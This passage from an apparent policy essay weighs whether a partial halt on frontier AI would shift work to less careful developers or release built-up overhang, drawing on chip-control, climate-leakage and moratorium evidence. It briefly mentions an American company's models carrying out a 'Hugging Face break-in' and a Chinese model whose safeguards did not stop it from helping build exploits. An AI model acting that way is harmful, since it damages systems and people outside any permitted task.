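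Heck's call for a national law partly answers this. A regulator able to block unsafe models would examine Anthropic's among the first, so the company was asking for a power that could do it great harm. Anthropic also promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did. But established companies can afford compliance more easily than new ones, and Heck's request to block chip sales to China would hold back foreign competitors. Support from rivals doesn't settle the question. Altman has little reason to help Anthropic, but Musk sells it data-centre capacity, and all the leading companies might gain from rules that keep others out.

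Sincere and self-serving executives can make the same speech about AI safety, so their willingness to accept rules that cost them money is better evidence of their motives. It would be hard to accuse a company of protecting its market if it supported a binding limit on its own most profitable model. But a company that dropped its support for a bill once it became likely to pass would have proved critics right that its concern was self-serving.

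The halt campaign is much less exposed to suspicion of self-interest, since PauseAI and MIRI sell no AI models. But campaigners have used the authority of AI executives. When Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the data-centre bill, his office cited Musk's wish to slow AI down, Hassabis's support for a pause if everyone else joined, and Amodei's willingness to try if other countries slowed too. Such statements are persuasive because they seem to go against the speakers' interests. If listeners decide that they serve those interests after all, campaigners who relied on them will lose some credibility too.

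People can distrust AI executives and still take the danger of AI seriously. Karpf, for example, wants the government to regulate AI companies more aggressively and hold them liable for the harm they cause, partly because he doesn't trust Amodei to set the pace.

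## Whether a partial halt shifts development to less careful developers

If a law stops only some developers, those who continue may be the least careful. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gave the first full account of this danger in her 2023 essay against a pause. She assumed that one or more Western countries would stop while everyone else continued at a steady but somewhat slower pace.

She expected some work to move abroad or continue in secret. Illegal laboratories would appear inside the halting countries and use computers elsewhere to escape detection. The researchers least concerned about safety would join foreign companies, and could work remotely. Governments outside the halt would encourage AI investment to get ahead while they could. Law-abiding companies would exploit loopholes, for instance by building models that were smaller than GPT-4 but more capable for their size.

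The rest of her list concerns the halt itself. Safety research would need official approval, which would slow it down, and enforcement would get harder as hardware became cheaper. Whether to lift the halt would become a culture war issue, and the halting countries might come into conflict over when to do it. They would also have hostile relations with everyone else, and would be somewhat tempted to go to war before outsiders' research went too far. As the outsiders caught up, the halting countries would face a deadline for ending the halt, whether or not it had served its purpose.

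### Evidence from the chip controls

No country has halted AI, so nobody can check the list directly. The closest comparison is the American restriction on chip sales to China, which also gives developers a reason to look for workarounds. Some seem to have found the ones Belrose described. In a policy paper summarised by the news site The Decoder, Anthropic says Chinese laboratories remain so close to the frontier partly because they use smuggled chips and reach American computing power through data centres in other countries. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to emphasise evasion.

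Her point about loopholes also looks sound. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. A company facing a legal limit on the size of its training runs would have the same incentive to use less compute.

Governments already promote AI. China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. A halt elsewhere would therefore be responsible only for any support it added.

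Beijing quickly reacted with hostility to Amodei's proposed AI slowdown, even though no halt had taken place (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Amodei's September essay combined the proposal with a request that Washington sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, so it is hard to say how much of the anger was about chips and how much was about slowing down.

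The claim that a partial halt would cause a brain drain has the least evidence behind it. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, DeepSeek's founder reportedly made a point of hiring homegrown researchers, so a Chinese company may not need researchers from the US to continue developing AI. Nobody seems to know whether the researchers who left would be the careless ones.

Careful companies can also fall behind careless ones within a single country. Experts told Fortune in July that a company that slowed down alone would risk this, and that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed checks on everyone. A binding law would mostly solve the problem in that country because it would stop careless companies too. The risk remains with voluntary pledges and laws that companies can easily evade.

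### How much leakage is too much

Suppose a partial halt stops 100 units of progress, each carrying one unit of risk, and outside developers create *r* times as much risk per unit. If *L* is the leakage rate, the share of the stopped progress that outside developers make instead, the halt removes 100 units of risk and adds 100 × *L* × *r*. Considering displacement alone, the halt therefore increases risk when *L* is greater than 1/*r*.

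If a halt stops 100 units of progress that each carry one unit of risk, and outsiders are twice as dangerous per unit, total risk stays the same when 50% of the stopped work leaks to them. If they are four times as dangerous, the break-even leakage rate is 25%. Leakage of 40% would reduce risk by 20 units in the first case and increase it by 60 in the second. If outsiders are no more dangerous than the developers they replace, risk rises only if they add more work than the halt stopped.

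The rule counts as leakage only the additional progress that the halt causes. A Chinese company that continues at its old speed while American companies stand still will close the gap, but this isn't leakage, because the company would have made that progress anyway. Someone who thinks the main danger is that a particular country gets ahead will worry about the narrowing gap even if leakage is zero, and the rule doesn't address that concern.

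It also leaves out what outsiders learn from the leaders. Suppose 40 units reappear abroad, but foreign developers also lose 20 units of progress because they have fewer American advances to copy. Net leakage is then 20%, and with *r* at 4, the halt lowers risk by 20 units instead of raising it by 60.

The rule also leaves out the value of delay. The same progress may be less dangerous if it comes after more safety research. Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, doubts that delay helps. He argues that American institutions have been getting worse at handling complex problems, so after a few extra years a less competent government could be in charge at the decisive moment. One reader of his essay replied that if AI is dangerous, smaller accidents will probably come first, and slower progress leaves more time to respond to them. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence for the reader's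 view, since it helped persuade Amodei to ask for a slowdown, but Washington's response tends to support Landau-Taylor.

### Leakage in climate policy and stem-cell research

Economists have studied leakage most thoroughly in climate policy, where a carbon price in one country can push polluting production into another. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion collected 310 estimates from 25 studies in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (2014). Without a charge on imports, the estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. If AI development leaked at the average rate, outside developers would have to be about seven times as dangerous as those that halted before a partial halt raised risk.

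Most of those estimates come from economic models. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan examined trade data in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (2019) and found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had caused leakage. But the EU had given exposed industries many of their permits free, so they had less reason to leave.

A partial halt could shift much more AI development abroad than a carbon price shifts cement production. A carbon price only makes production more expensive, whereas a halt forbids it, and a company can send a finished model abroad at almost no cost, unlike a shipload of cement. But relocating could be harder for frontier developers, who depend on chips from very few suppliers, than for cement makers, who can find fuel and limestone in most countries.

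Stem-cell research is a closer match in one respect, because its scientists and ideas are mobile. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used citation records to estimate that American research fell 35% to 40% short of the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the later recovery came from elite universities and Americans who collaborated with foreign partners.

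The stem-cell study measured what the United States lost, so it doesn't give a leakage rate. The policy was also far milder than a halt, because scientists could still use private money, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion of state funding. Even so, the study suggests that a restriction can reduce research quickly and that capable researchers may need only a few years to get around it.

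### The gap between American and Chinese models

Most people expect displaced development to go to China, but estimates of how far China is behind the frontier vary considerably. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Caixin Global (2026) reported in the same month that the best Chinese model in Stanford's AI Index scored within 2.7% of the best American one, though a percentage gap in test scores is little guide to how long it would take to close.

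In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, for general text ability, while costing 40% less. The headline overstated the result, since Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 158 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gap represents a little over four months of progress at that rate.

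That conversion is rough because progress has not been steady. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, were on average eight points and four months behind the best closed ones. At that faster rate, five points would be about two and a half months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months. The newsletter essay *On Kimi K3* estimates at least four months and probably six, partly because Kimi seemed to do better on tests than in practical use.

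By late November the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months and pointed to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying from American models. The 2026 estimates range from roughly four to nine months, close to the six months that Scher and colleagues thought a halt by the United States alone might gain.

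All these figures describe the gap while both countries are racing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful question for anyone considering a slowdown is how the gap would change if the Americans slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces with its own chips, talent and data and what it derives from the United States. The part derived from the United States includes smuggled chips, espionage, researchers returning from abroad and help from American models.

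Nobody knows how much of the Chinese laboratories' speed comes from American sources. If it were half, and a halt cut off those sources, the laboratories would take 14 months to close a seven-month gap.

### What followers learn from leaders

The most disputed American contribution is distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but the dispute is over companies that use false accounts to copy a competitor's. Anthropic says four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. SCSP, an American think tank that wants to protect the US lead, repeats the figures but notes that they are allegations by the company that sells Claude. It also acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances, and that no one can tell from test scores how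 much of the improvement came from those advances and how much from copying.

*America First*, a newsletter essay, observes that American laboratories have adopted several techniques pioneered in China. Its author still thinks Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models, and concludes that slowing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere too. If so, net leakage would be lower than it would be if outsiders relied only on their own work, and might be negative for a while.

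How long that lasted would depend on what the leaders had already released. Chinese companies could go on learning from existing American models during a halt, unless the halt also withdrew them. That would help them catch up with the Americans, but it would help much less with overtaking them, since there would be no better model to copy. Companies outside the halt might therefore catch up soon and then slow down. Belrose's deadline would still arrive, because politicians would see foreign companies catching up and demand an end to the halt.

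### How much less careful outsiders are

Less evidence exists about *r*. The American and British governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3 together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the latest frontier models at cyberattacks. But its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive operations and the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot, the model's developer, also planned to let anyone download it, which would let users run it without the company's supervision.

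For misuse, *r* could be well above 1, at least when Kimi is the outsider. That doesn't mean Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of their models, since an American company's models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. Developers' records are also hard to compare, because the laboratory with the strongest model faces dangers that a follower hasn't met yet.

The comparison should also be between the developers who stop and those who actually take over their work. If an American halt moved work to a British company under strict supervision, *r* might be below 1, but it could be far higher than an estimate based on Kimi's safeguards if the work moved to a secret military project.

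### Warnings that attract competitors

Even if no law passes, campaigners could also speed up development by convincing people that AI will be powerful. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that this has already happened. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to the organisation now called MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped to found OpenAI months later. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, citing ideas about alignment that came from the same movement. People worried about AI also supplied these companies with money and recruits.

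He recalls asking prominent members of the movement, including the head of MIRI, about this risk in 2013. He writes that they agreed publicity might well accelerate AI but offered no argument that the benefits would outweigh this. He expects campaigners to repeat the mistake with governments. He predicts that if they convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, the government will fund AI for military purposes, as it has with other powerful technologies, and the same researchers will continue the same work for the armed forces.

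Landau-Taylor's history is persuasive about how particular companies began, but it explains today's race less well. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, and the prospect of profit explains this well enough. Landau-Taylor himself thinks that competition for profit between American companies drove the acceleration. Without the warnings, other founders would probably have entered such a promising business, though perhaps some years later, and that delay would still matter to people who think time is short.

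The rivalry with China also has its own causes. The magazine Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to Beijing's 2017 plan, which people in the technology and defence industries noticed at once. It also attributes these fears partly to misunderstandings of China's aims.

Most of the warnings in his account also came before anyone campaigned for a halt. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founded before the 2023 open letter. The best case for extending his argument to the halt campaign is that Musk signed the letter in March 2023 and announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. But Musk had helped found OpenAI eight years earlier, so he was already interested in AI before the letter.

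The prediction about government has come partly true. The US government clearly regards frontier AI as a matter of national security, but private companies still develop it. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations described reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. Around the same time, export controls led the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

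It is also doubtful that warnings of extinction produced this interest. Trump dismisses those warnings but still wants to win the AI race. Landau-Taylor could answer that officials may accept that AI is powerful and reject that it is dangerous, and that campaigners can't control which claim officials remember. That is a real risk of the campaign, but executives selling AI also tell people it is powerful, and they have much larger advertising budgets.

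### Keeping chips out of reach

Supporters of restrictions answer the leakage argument mainly by pointing to export controls. If American companies stopped buying chips for new models, manufacturers would look for other customers, and without export controls they could sell the chips to foreign competitors. A law that combined a halt with export controls, as the Sanders data-centre bill would, could keep leakage much lower.

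The United States has considerable power to limit a shift of development to China. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that the best chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on equipment from America and its allies. An analysis cited in Anthropic's policy paper projects that Huawei will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, less than a tenth of what the four big American companies plan to spend in one year.

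Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant factor in the AI gap with China that the United States can control. Anthropic would benefit from weaker competitors, but observers with less at stake agree that export controls have some effect. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) judged that the controls had substantially slowed China but were not an absolute barrier. It also said that controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. This is a weakness for a halt, because one successful run may be enough to produce a dangerous model.

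Controls may also not last as long as a halt would need to. In *Why America Wins* (2025), the AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if America enforced the controls strictly. CEPA thinks China will reach advanced AI within a few years whatever happens. MIRI's researchers think a halt might have to last decades. A partial halt backed by controls could therefore limit leakage for several years. After that it would need China's agreement, and Beijing's response to Amodei suggests that the controls make this agreement harder to get.

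### Waiting until enough countries join

Governments could avoid displacement by agreeing that a treaty binds nobody until enough of them have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including developed countries responsible for 55% of the developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. If an AI treaty took effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it, it would not require either to stop alone. Work could still move to a third country, but Scher and colleagues think that country would need a couple of years to catch up.

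AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the two countries send inspectors into each other's laboratories. It argues that inspectors who can observe a whole laboratory could easily spot a forbidden training run. A secret laboratory would be much harder to find.

If a treaty to halt AI development takes effect only after certain countries ratify it, one reluctant country can delay the halt for everyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not taken effect. A similar requirement for AI would make a partial halt less likely, but it would also raise the chance that no halt happens at all. Nor would it prevent a partial halt if Congress passed a domestic ban first, as Leicht expects, unless that ban contained a similar condition.

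### Whether it matters who leads

Some people who fear losing control of AI think it doesn't matter who leads. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

If no developer could control such a system, extra care would make no difference and *r* would be close to 1. A partial halt would then be unlikely to add risk by shifting work to other developers, and any delay would be a gain. But the halt would only postpone the disaster unless someone used the time to extend it or learn how to control AI. This is why MIRI's researchers can worry less than Amodei about whether Chinese developers are careless and still insist that a halt include them.

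In November, Amodei (2026) rejected the premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He thinks that whether they lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, *r* could be large, and an American halt that handed the work to careless developers could be a disaster.

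Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues more modestly that concern for safety affects the race so little that it is unclear whether it helps or hurts the United States. This is plausible for testing and reporting rules, which cost a large company little, but it can't be true of a law that stopped every frontier laboratory in the United States.

The answer also depends on the kind of harm. Even if nobody could control a superintelligence, criminals and governments can already use weaker models against their enemies, and the developer's safeguards affect how much harm results.

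## Whether the end of a halt brings a sudden jump in capability

The jump in capability that critics fear at the end of a halt would come from overhang, and Leicht thinks little overhang exists today. How much overhang a halt would add depends on what it forbids, how long it lasts and how it ends.

### What can build up

Four things can build up while developers are barred from training larger models. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more computing power (better price-performance). The stock of installed chips grows, researchers find better algorithms, and investors may have money waiting. Each kind of ban stops only some of these.

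| | Ban on large training runs | Ban on making AI chips | Ban on research into better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | Keeps improving, though more slowly if demand falls | Designs may improve, but nobody can buy the new chips | Keeps improving |
| Stock of chips | Keeps growing, because people still run existing models | Stops growing and slowly wears out | Keeps growing |
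| Algorithms | Improve through small experiments | Keep improving | Mostly stop improving, apart from secret work |
| Money | Waits or goes elsewhere | Moves towards research and existing chips | Moves towards bigger training runs, unless another rule forbids them |

Belrose complained in 2023 that most proposals, including the open letter and PauseAI's, left out research on new hardware. She thought such research would be much harder to ban, because the same processors go into games consoles and scientific computers. She also pointed out that better hardware strengthens existing models during a halt, since they do better when they have the computing power to try many answers and check their work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that even if companies had to spend all their computing power on serving customers, their engineers would go on making models cheaper to run,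 and the companies might stockpile training data before the rule took effect.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're not ready* that his ideal pause would cover all three columns of the table. That would leave the least overhang, but it is also the most demanding version and so the least likely to survive the bargaining that Leicht describes.

### The arithmetic for chips

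Belrose assumed that computing performance per dollar would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a developer with an unchanged budget could buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year halt (four doublings) and about 2.3 times as much after a three-year halt (1.2 doublings).

Her doubling time matches the 2.46 years in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, but the newest estimate is faster. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 3.3 times as much performance after three years and about 54 times as much after ten. Epoch AI's uncertainty range of 36% to 66% a year puts the three-year figure between 2.5 and 4.6 times.

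The two estimates use different measures, so not all of the difference between them is due to acceleration. Progress is also uneven. Price-performance barely moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. A one-year halt might therefore produce almost no gain or a doubling, depending on when it fell.

### A lower level reached at a faster rate

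Without a halt, developers would increase their training compute by far more than 3.3 times. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow 125 times in three years. A developer coming out of a three-year halt with the same budget and better chips would therefore have less than a thirtieth of the training compute it would have had without the halt.

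But the 3.3-fold increase would be available all at once when a three-year halt ended. Price-performance alone would therefore produce a jump equal to about nine months of normal growth in compute, which is smaller than most discussions of overhang suggest.

The rest of the normal growth comes mainly from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5 times a year, and 3.5 multiplied by 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the observed growth in compute. To return immediately to the old path after a three-year halt, a developer would have to spend roughly 43 times as much on a training run as before. Even a company that had the money could not spend it quickly. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that further growth requires new chip factories.

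If spending had been about to level off anyway, training compute would have grown only as fast as price-performance, and a developer leaving a halt could return almost immediately to the path it would have followed without the halt. A halt that begins near the end of the spending boom would therefore cause a smaller permanent setback, because developers could catch up more fully when it ended.

Chips already installed are a faster source of growth than new construction. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. If that continued through a three-year halt because people wanted to run existing models, the stock would end up about 16 times as large. Developers could switch those chips from serving customers to training in far less time than it takes to build a data centre. (The 16 already includes the improvement in each chip, so it replaces the 3.3 and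 should not be multiplied by it.)

Better algorithms multiply the effect. If they cut the compute needed threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, three years of improvement would be worth a 27-fold increase in compute. Together with the larger stock, that is equivalent to about 420 times the original compute. Without a halt, the same calculation gives 125 × 27, or nearly 3,400 times. The developer would therefore still be behind, by about nine months at the old pace, but it would gain more than two years' worth of progress in the months a large training run takes.

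### Why the speed could matter more than the level

Belrose mainly worries that a sudden jump would deprive developers of feedback. Developers find faults in a model by using it, then correct them in the next one. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, they can also use a well-tested model to help check its successor. When capability rises by two years' worth in one step, they have no intermediate models to learn from, and a fault that would have been a nuisance in one of those might first appear in a system able to do serious harm. Lawmakers, security teams and users would also have had no intermediate models to adapt to. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, gives the same reason for thinking gradual progress is safer.

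A cautious developer might still train several models of increasing size rather than use the full 420-fold increase in effective compute in a single run. Competition makes this less likely, because every rival would leave the halt at the same time with the same backlog, and the first to use all of it would take the lead.

The economist Li Gan (2026) models this question in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. It assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is using it for research, and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. If a laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start, Gan's formula implies that it then needs about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the last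 milestone by only about five months.

Gan's model divides the risk into two kinds. One comes from keeping an AI model of a given capability in use, and it grows every month. The other comes from training a stronger AI model, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. To isolate the effect of faster catch-up, Gan assumes that safety research during the pause achieves nothing. The early pause still lowers the 75% chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory waits while its AI models are fairly harmless and then spends less time with the dangerous ones. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory waits with a dangerous AI model in use.

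The model assumes that faster catch-up does not add to the total danger, so it does not answer the critics' greatest fear. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the monthly danger of training new models, the total stays the same, because the laboratory needs half as many months. But the total doubles if each month becomes four times as dangerous, and Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could then add risk. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth, and the 75% is an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, so the model is more useful for identifying the disagreement than for settling it.

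### Whether chips would keep improving

These calculations all assume that the inputs grow during a halt as they would have without one. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes this, arguing that a pause would also reduce investment in chip research, chip production and supporting infrastructure, as well as the number of people entering the field. Each of these is a bottleneck, so progress could leap ahead after a pause only if nearly all of them had eased during it.

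Recent data give this objection some support. In Epoch AI's data on 24 AI chips, price-performance grew 49% a year while quarterly spending on those chips rose about sixteenfold, from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025. Chipmakers with far fewer customers would have less money to develop the next generation. Belrose's slower rate, from the years before the boom, may be a better guide to what would happen during a halt.

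A ban on training might not cut demand for chips much, because AI companies also need them to serve their customers. Continued investment would depend largely on how long investors expected the halt to last. If they expected it to end within a year, they might keep building to be ready, but if they expected it to last ten years, many would put their money elsewhere. A short halt could therefore leave more overhang per year than a long one.

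### Whether ideas would keep coming

The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain part of the calculation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of between three and 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of between four and eight, with wide margins of error, depending on the method and on which family of Meta's Llama models is the reference. At a factor of eight a year, a three-year backlog of ideas would reduce the computation needed about 500-fold, compared with 27-fold at a factor of three.

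Researchers also disagree about whether a ban on large training runs would slow this work. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing power each had taken to develop. Half could have been developed under a limit of eight H100 chips, or under a limit equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. He concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

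*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides evidence for the opposite view. By its estimate, 88% of the efficiency gained by 2023 came from two changes: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both improve efficiency more in larger models, so the gains depend on ever more compute.

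These findings can both be right, because an idea may take little compute to develop and still help only a large model. Researchers could collect such ideas on small machines for years during a halt, and the benefits would arrive together when large training runs resumed. But they might not recognise the best ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that advances of this kind did nothing for a small test model, or made it slightly worse, and someone who saw only that result would probably have discarded the idea. A ban on large runs would therefore make it harder to tell which ideas work, which would slow algorithmic progress but not stop it.

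The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would reduce the backlog if governments could enforce it, but a few people with eight chips would be much harder to detect than a data centre.

### Ending a halt by stages

In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, describes two simple pictures of what happens after a pause. In one, developers catch up with an underlying curve that kept rising during the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays everything afterwards by three years. The group expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two.

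Regulators could make the second scenario more likely by raising the limit on training compute fivefold each year instead of lifting it all at once. Developers were increasing their training compute at that rate before the halt, so larger training runs would raise capability no faster than they used to. Chips not needed for training would keep serving customers. Better algorithms would still add to the pace, so regulators would have to raise the limit more slowly if a backlog of ideas had built up.

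Belrose thinks a phase-out can't fully solve the problem, because the hardware legally available would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. That is true only if the regulator means to let developers catch up completely by some date, rather than keep them permanently behind where they would have been. Her political objection is better, because a government that sees outsiders catching up may not keep to a careful schedule. There will be no schedule to keep to if the halt ends because someone breaks it.

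### When AI does the research

The supporter of a halt who objected to Leicht's essay thought overhang hardly mattered, because progress will speed up far more when AI systems take over AI research from people. If that is about to happen anyway, a few years' backlog of chips might seem minor.

But automated research runs on chips, so an overhang would make it faster. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, estimates this effect for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The deal would pause software progress from about 2030 while the two countries kept building data centres. Forethought uses the plan's own figures, in which compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an explosion of AI-driven research about five times as fast. If the deal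 broke down in 2033, such an explosion would run 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. By 2040 it would run about 600 times as fast and take less than a day.

The numbers come from multiplying guesses together, and training runs, experiments and human decisions might all take longer than a day however many chips are available. Still, a dangerous jump seems most likely after a halt that stops AI research just before it becomes automated and lets chips accumulate in the meantime.

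As with Leicht's botched halt, the added danger matters less to someone who already expects catastrophe. Forethought worries more about the case in which the default risk is 10% and a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion. In that case, the overhang could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

The AI Futures Project accepts that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolved. It proposes letting each side destroy the other's new computing power if the deal fails, according to the summary in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that either country could attack the other's without starting a world war, and each country's chips would have kill switches controlled by the other country.

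Forethought doubts that governments would punish a cheat, since they would lose their own data centres too. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking, but here the same fear would stop governments from acting against the cheat. Detection might also take days, which would be too long. Forethought leans towards an alternative in which governments ban new chip factories and data centres and let software advance slowly. Less untapped capability would build up, and governments could still add chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to scrap factories they had already built. But improved software is easier to steal than a data centre, and Forethought thinks that gaining capability through more hardware is probably safer than gaining it through better software.

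Overhang may also make a halt more likely to collapse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. Because compute keeps growing, after two years the follower would need only 5.74 months. The shorter that period, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and in Gan's example the monitoring becomes too expensive for the agreement to hold after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months. Plan A's main pause is meant to last five years. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the exact dates mean little, but the model suggests that a treaty that lets chips accumulate needs steadily better inspection to stay as safe as it was.

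### Overhang in other technologies

If overhang were a general feature of interrupted technologies, history should contain examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for steady growth, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend, driven by an input that had kept improving.

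No case was a good example of a pause followed by a sudden jump in capability. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry, and jet engines developed for aircraft during the pause later became available to private buyers. Drivers then broke the record repeatedly within two years, but they did not quite regain the earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again. Fibre-optic cables show a clearer pause and catch-up, but the pause had a technical cause: the next generation needed three improvements at once. The discussion under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* also mentions the growth of the American navy between the world wars as a partial match, though no other great power's navy followed the same pattern.

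AI Impacts concludes that AI progress after a halt would more probably resume at a similar or slower rate than leap ahead, for several reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. The coalition that won a temporary ban is usually still there when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has become poorer. A ban also drives away investors and students, and talent returns more slowly than money. And if the banned technology was a major source of demand for its main input, that input improves more slowly.

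This is good evidence that a jump is not the normal result of a pause. It is weaker evidence about AI, because few technologies on those graphs had been banned and then released while a vital input grew several-fold each year, and none could help with its own development.

### How three moratoria ended

The best-known research moratorium began in July 1974, when a committee of scientists at the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, until they understood the hazards. In February 1975, attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk, and the following year the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines. Officials later relaxed some of them, but AI Impacts notes that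 the rules are still stricter than before the moratorium.

The field grew quickly after the moratorium. Genentech, an early biotechnology company, was founded in 1976, and by 1978 its scientists and their partners had made human insulin in bacteria. But the method was only a few years old when the moratorium began, and the pause lasted about seven months, so probably little of the growth came from work saved up during the pause.

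In the second case, research resumed even more slowly. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous (gain-of-function research). It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a system for reviewing each proposal. More than a year later, officials had approved only two influenza projects under the new system. Because each proposal needed review, a laboratory that had spent three years preparing experiments could not have carried them all out in the first month.

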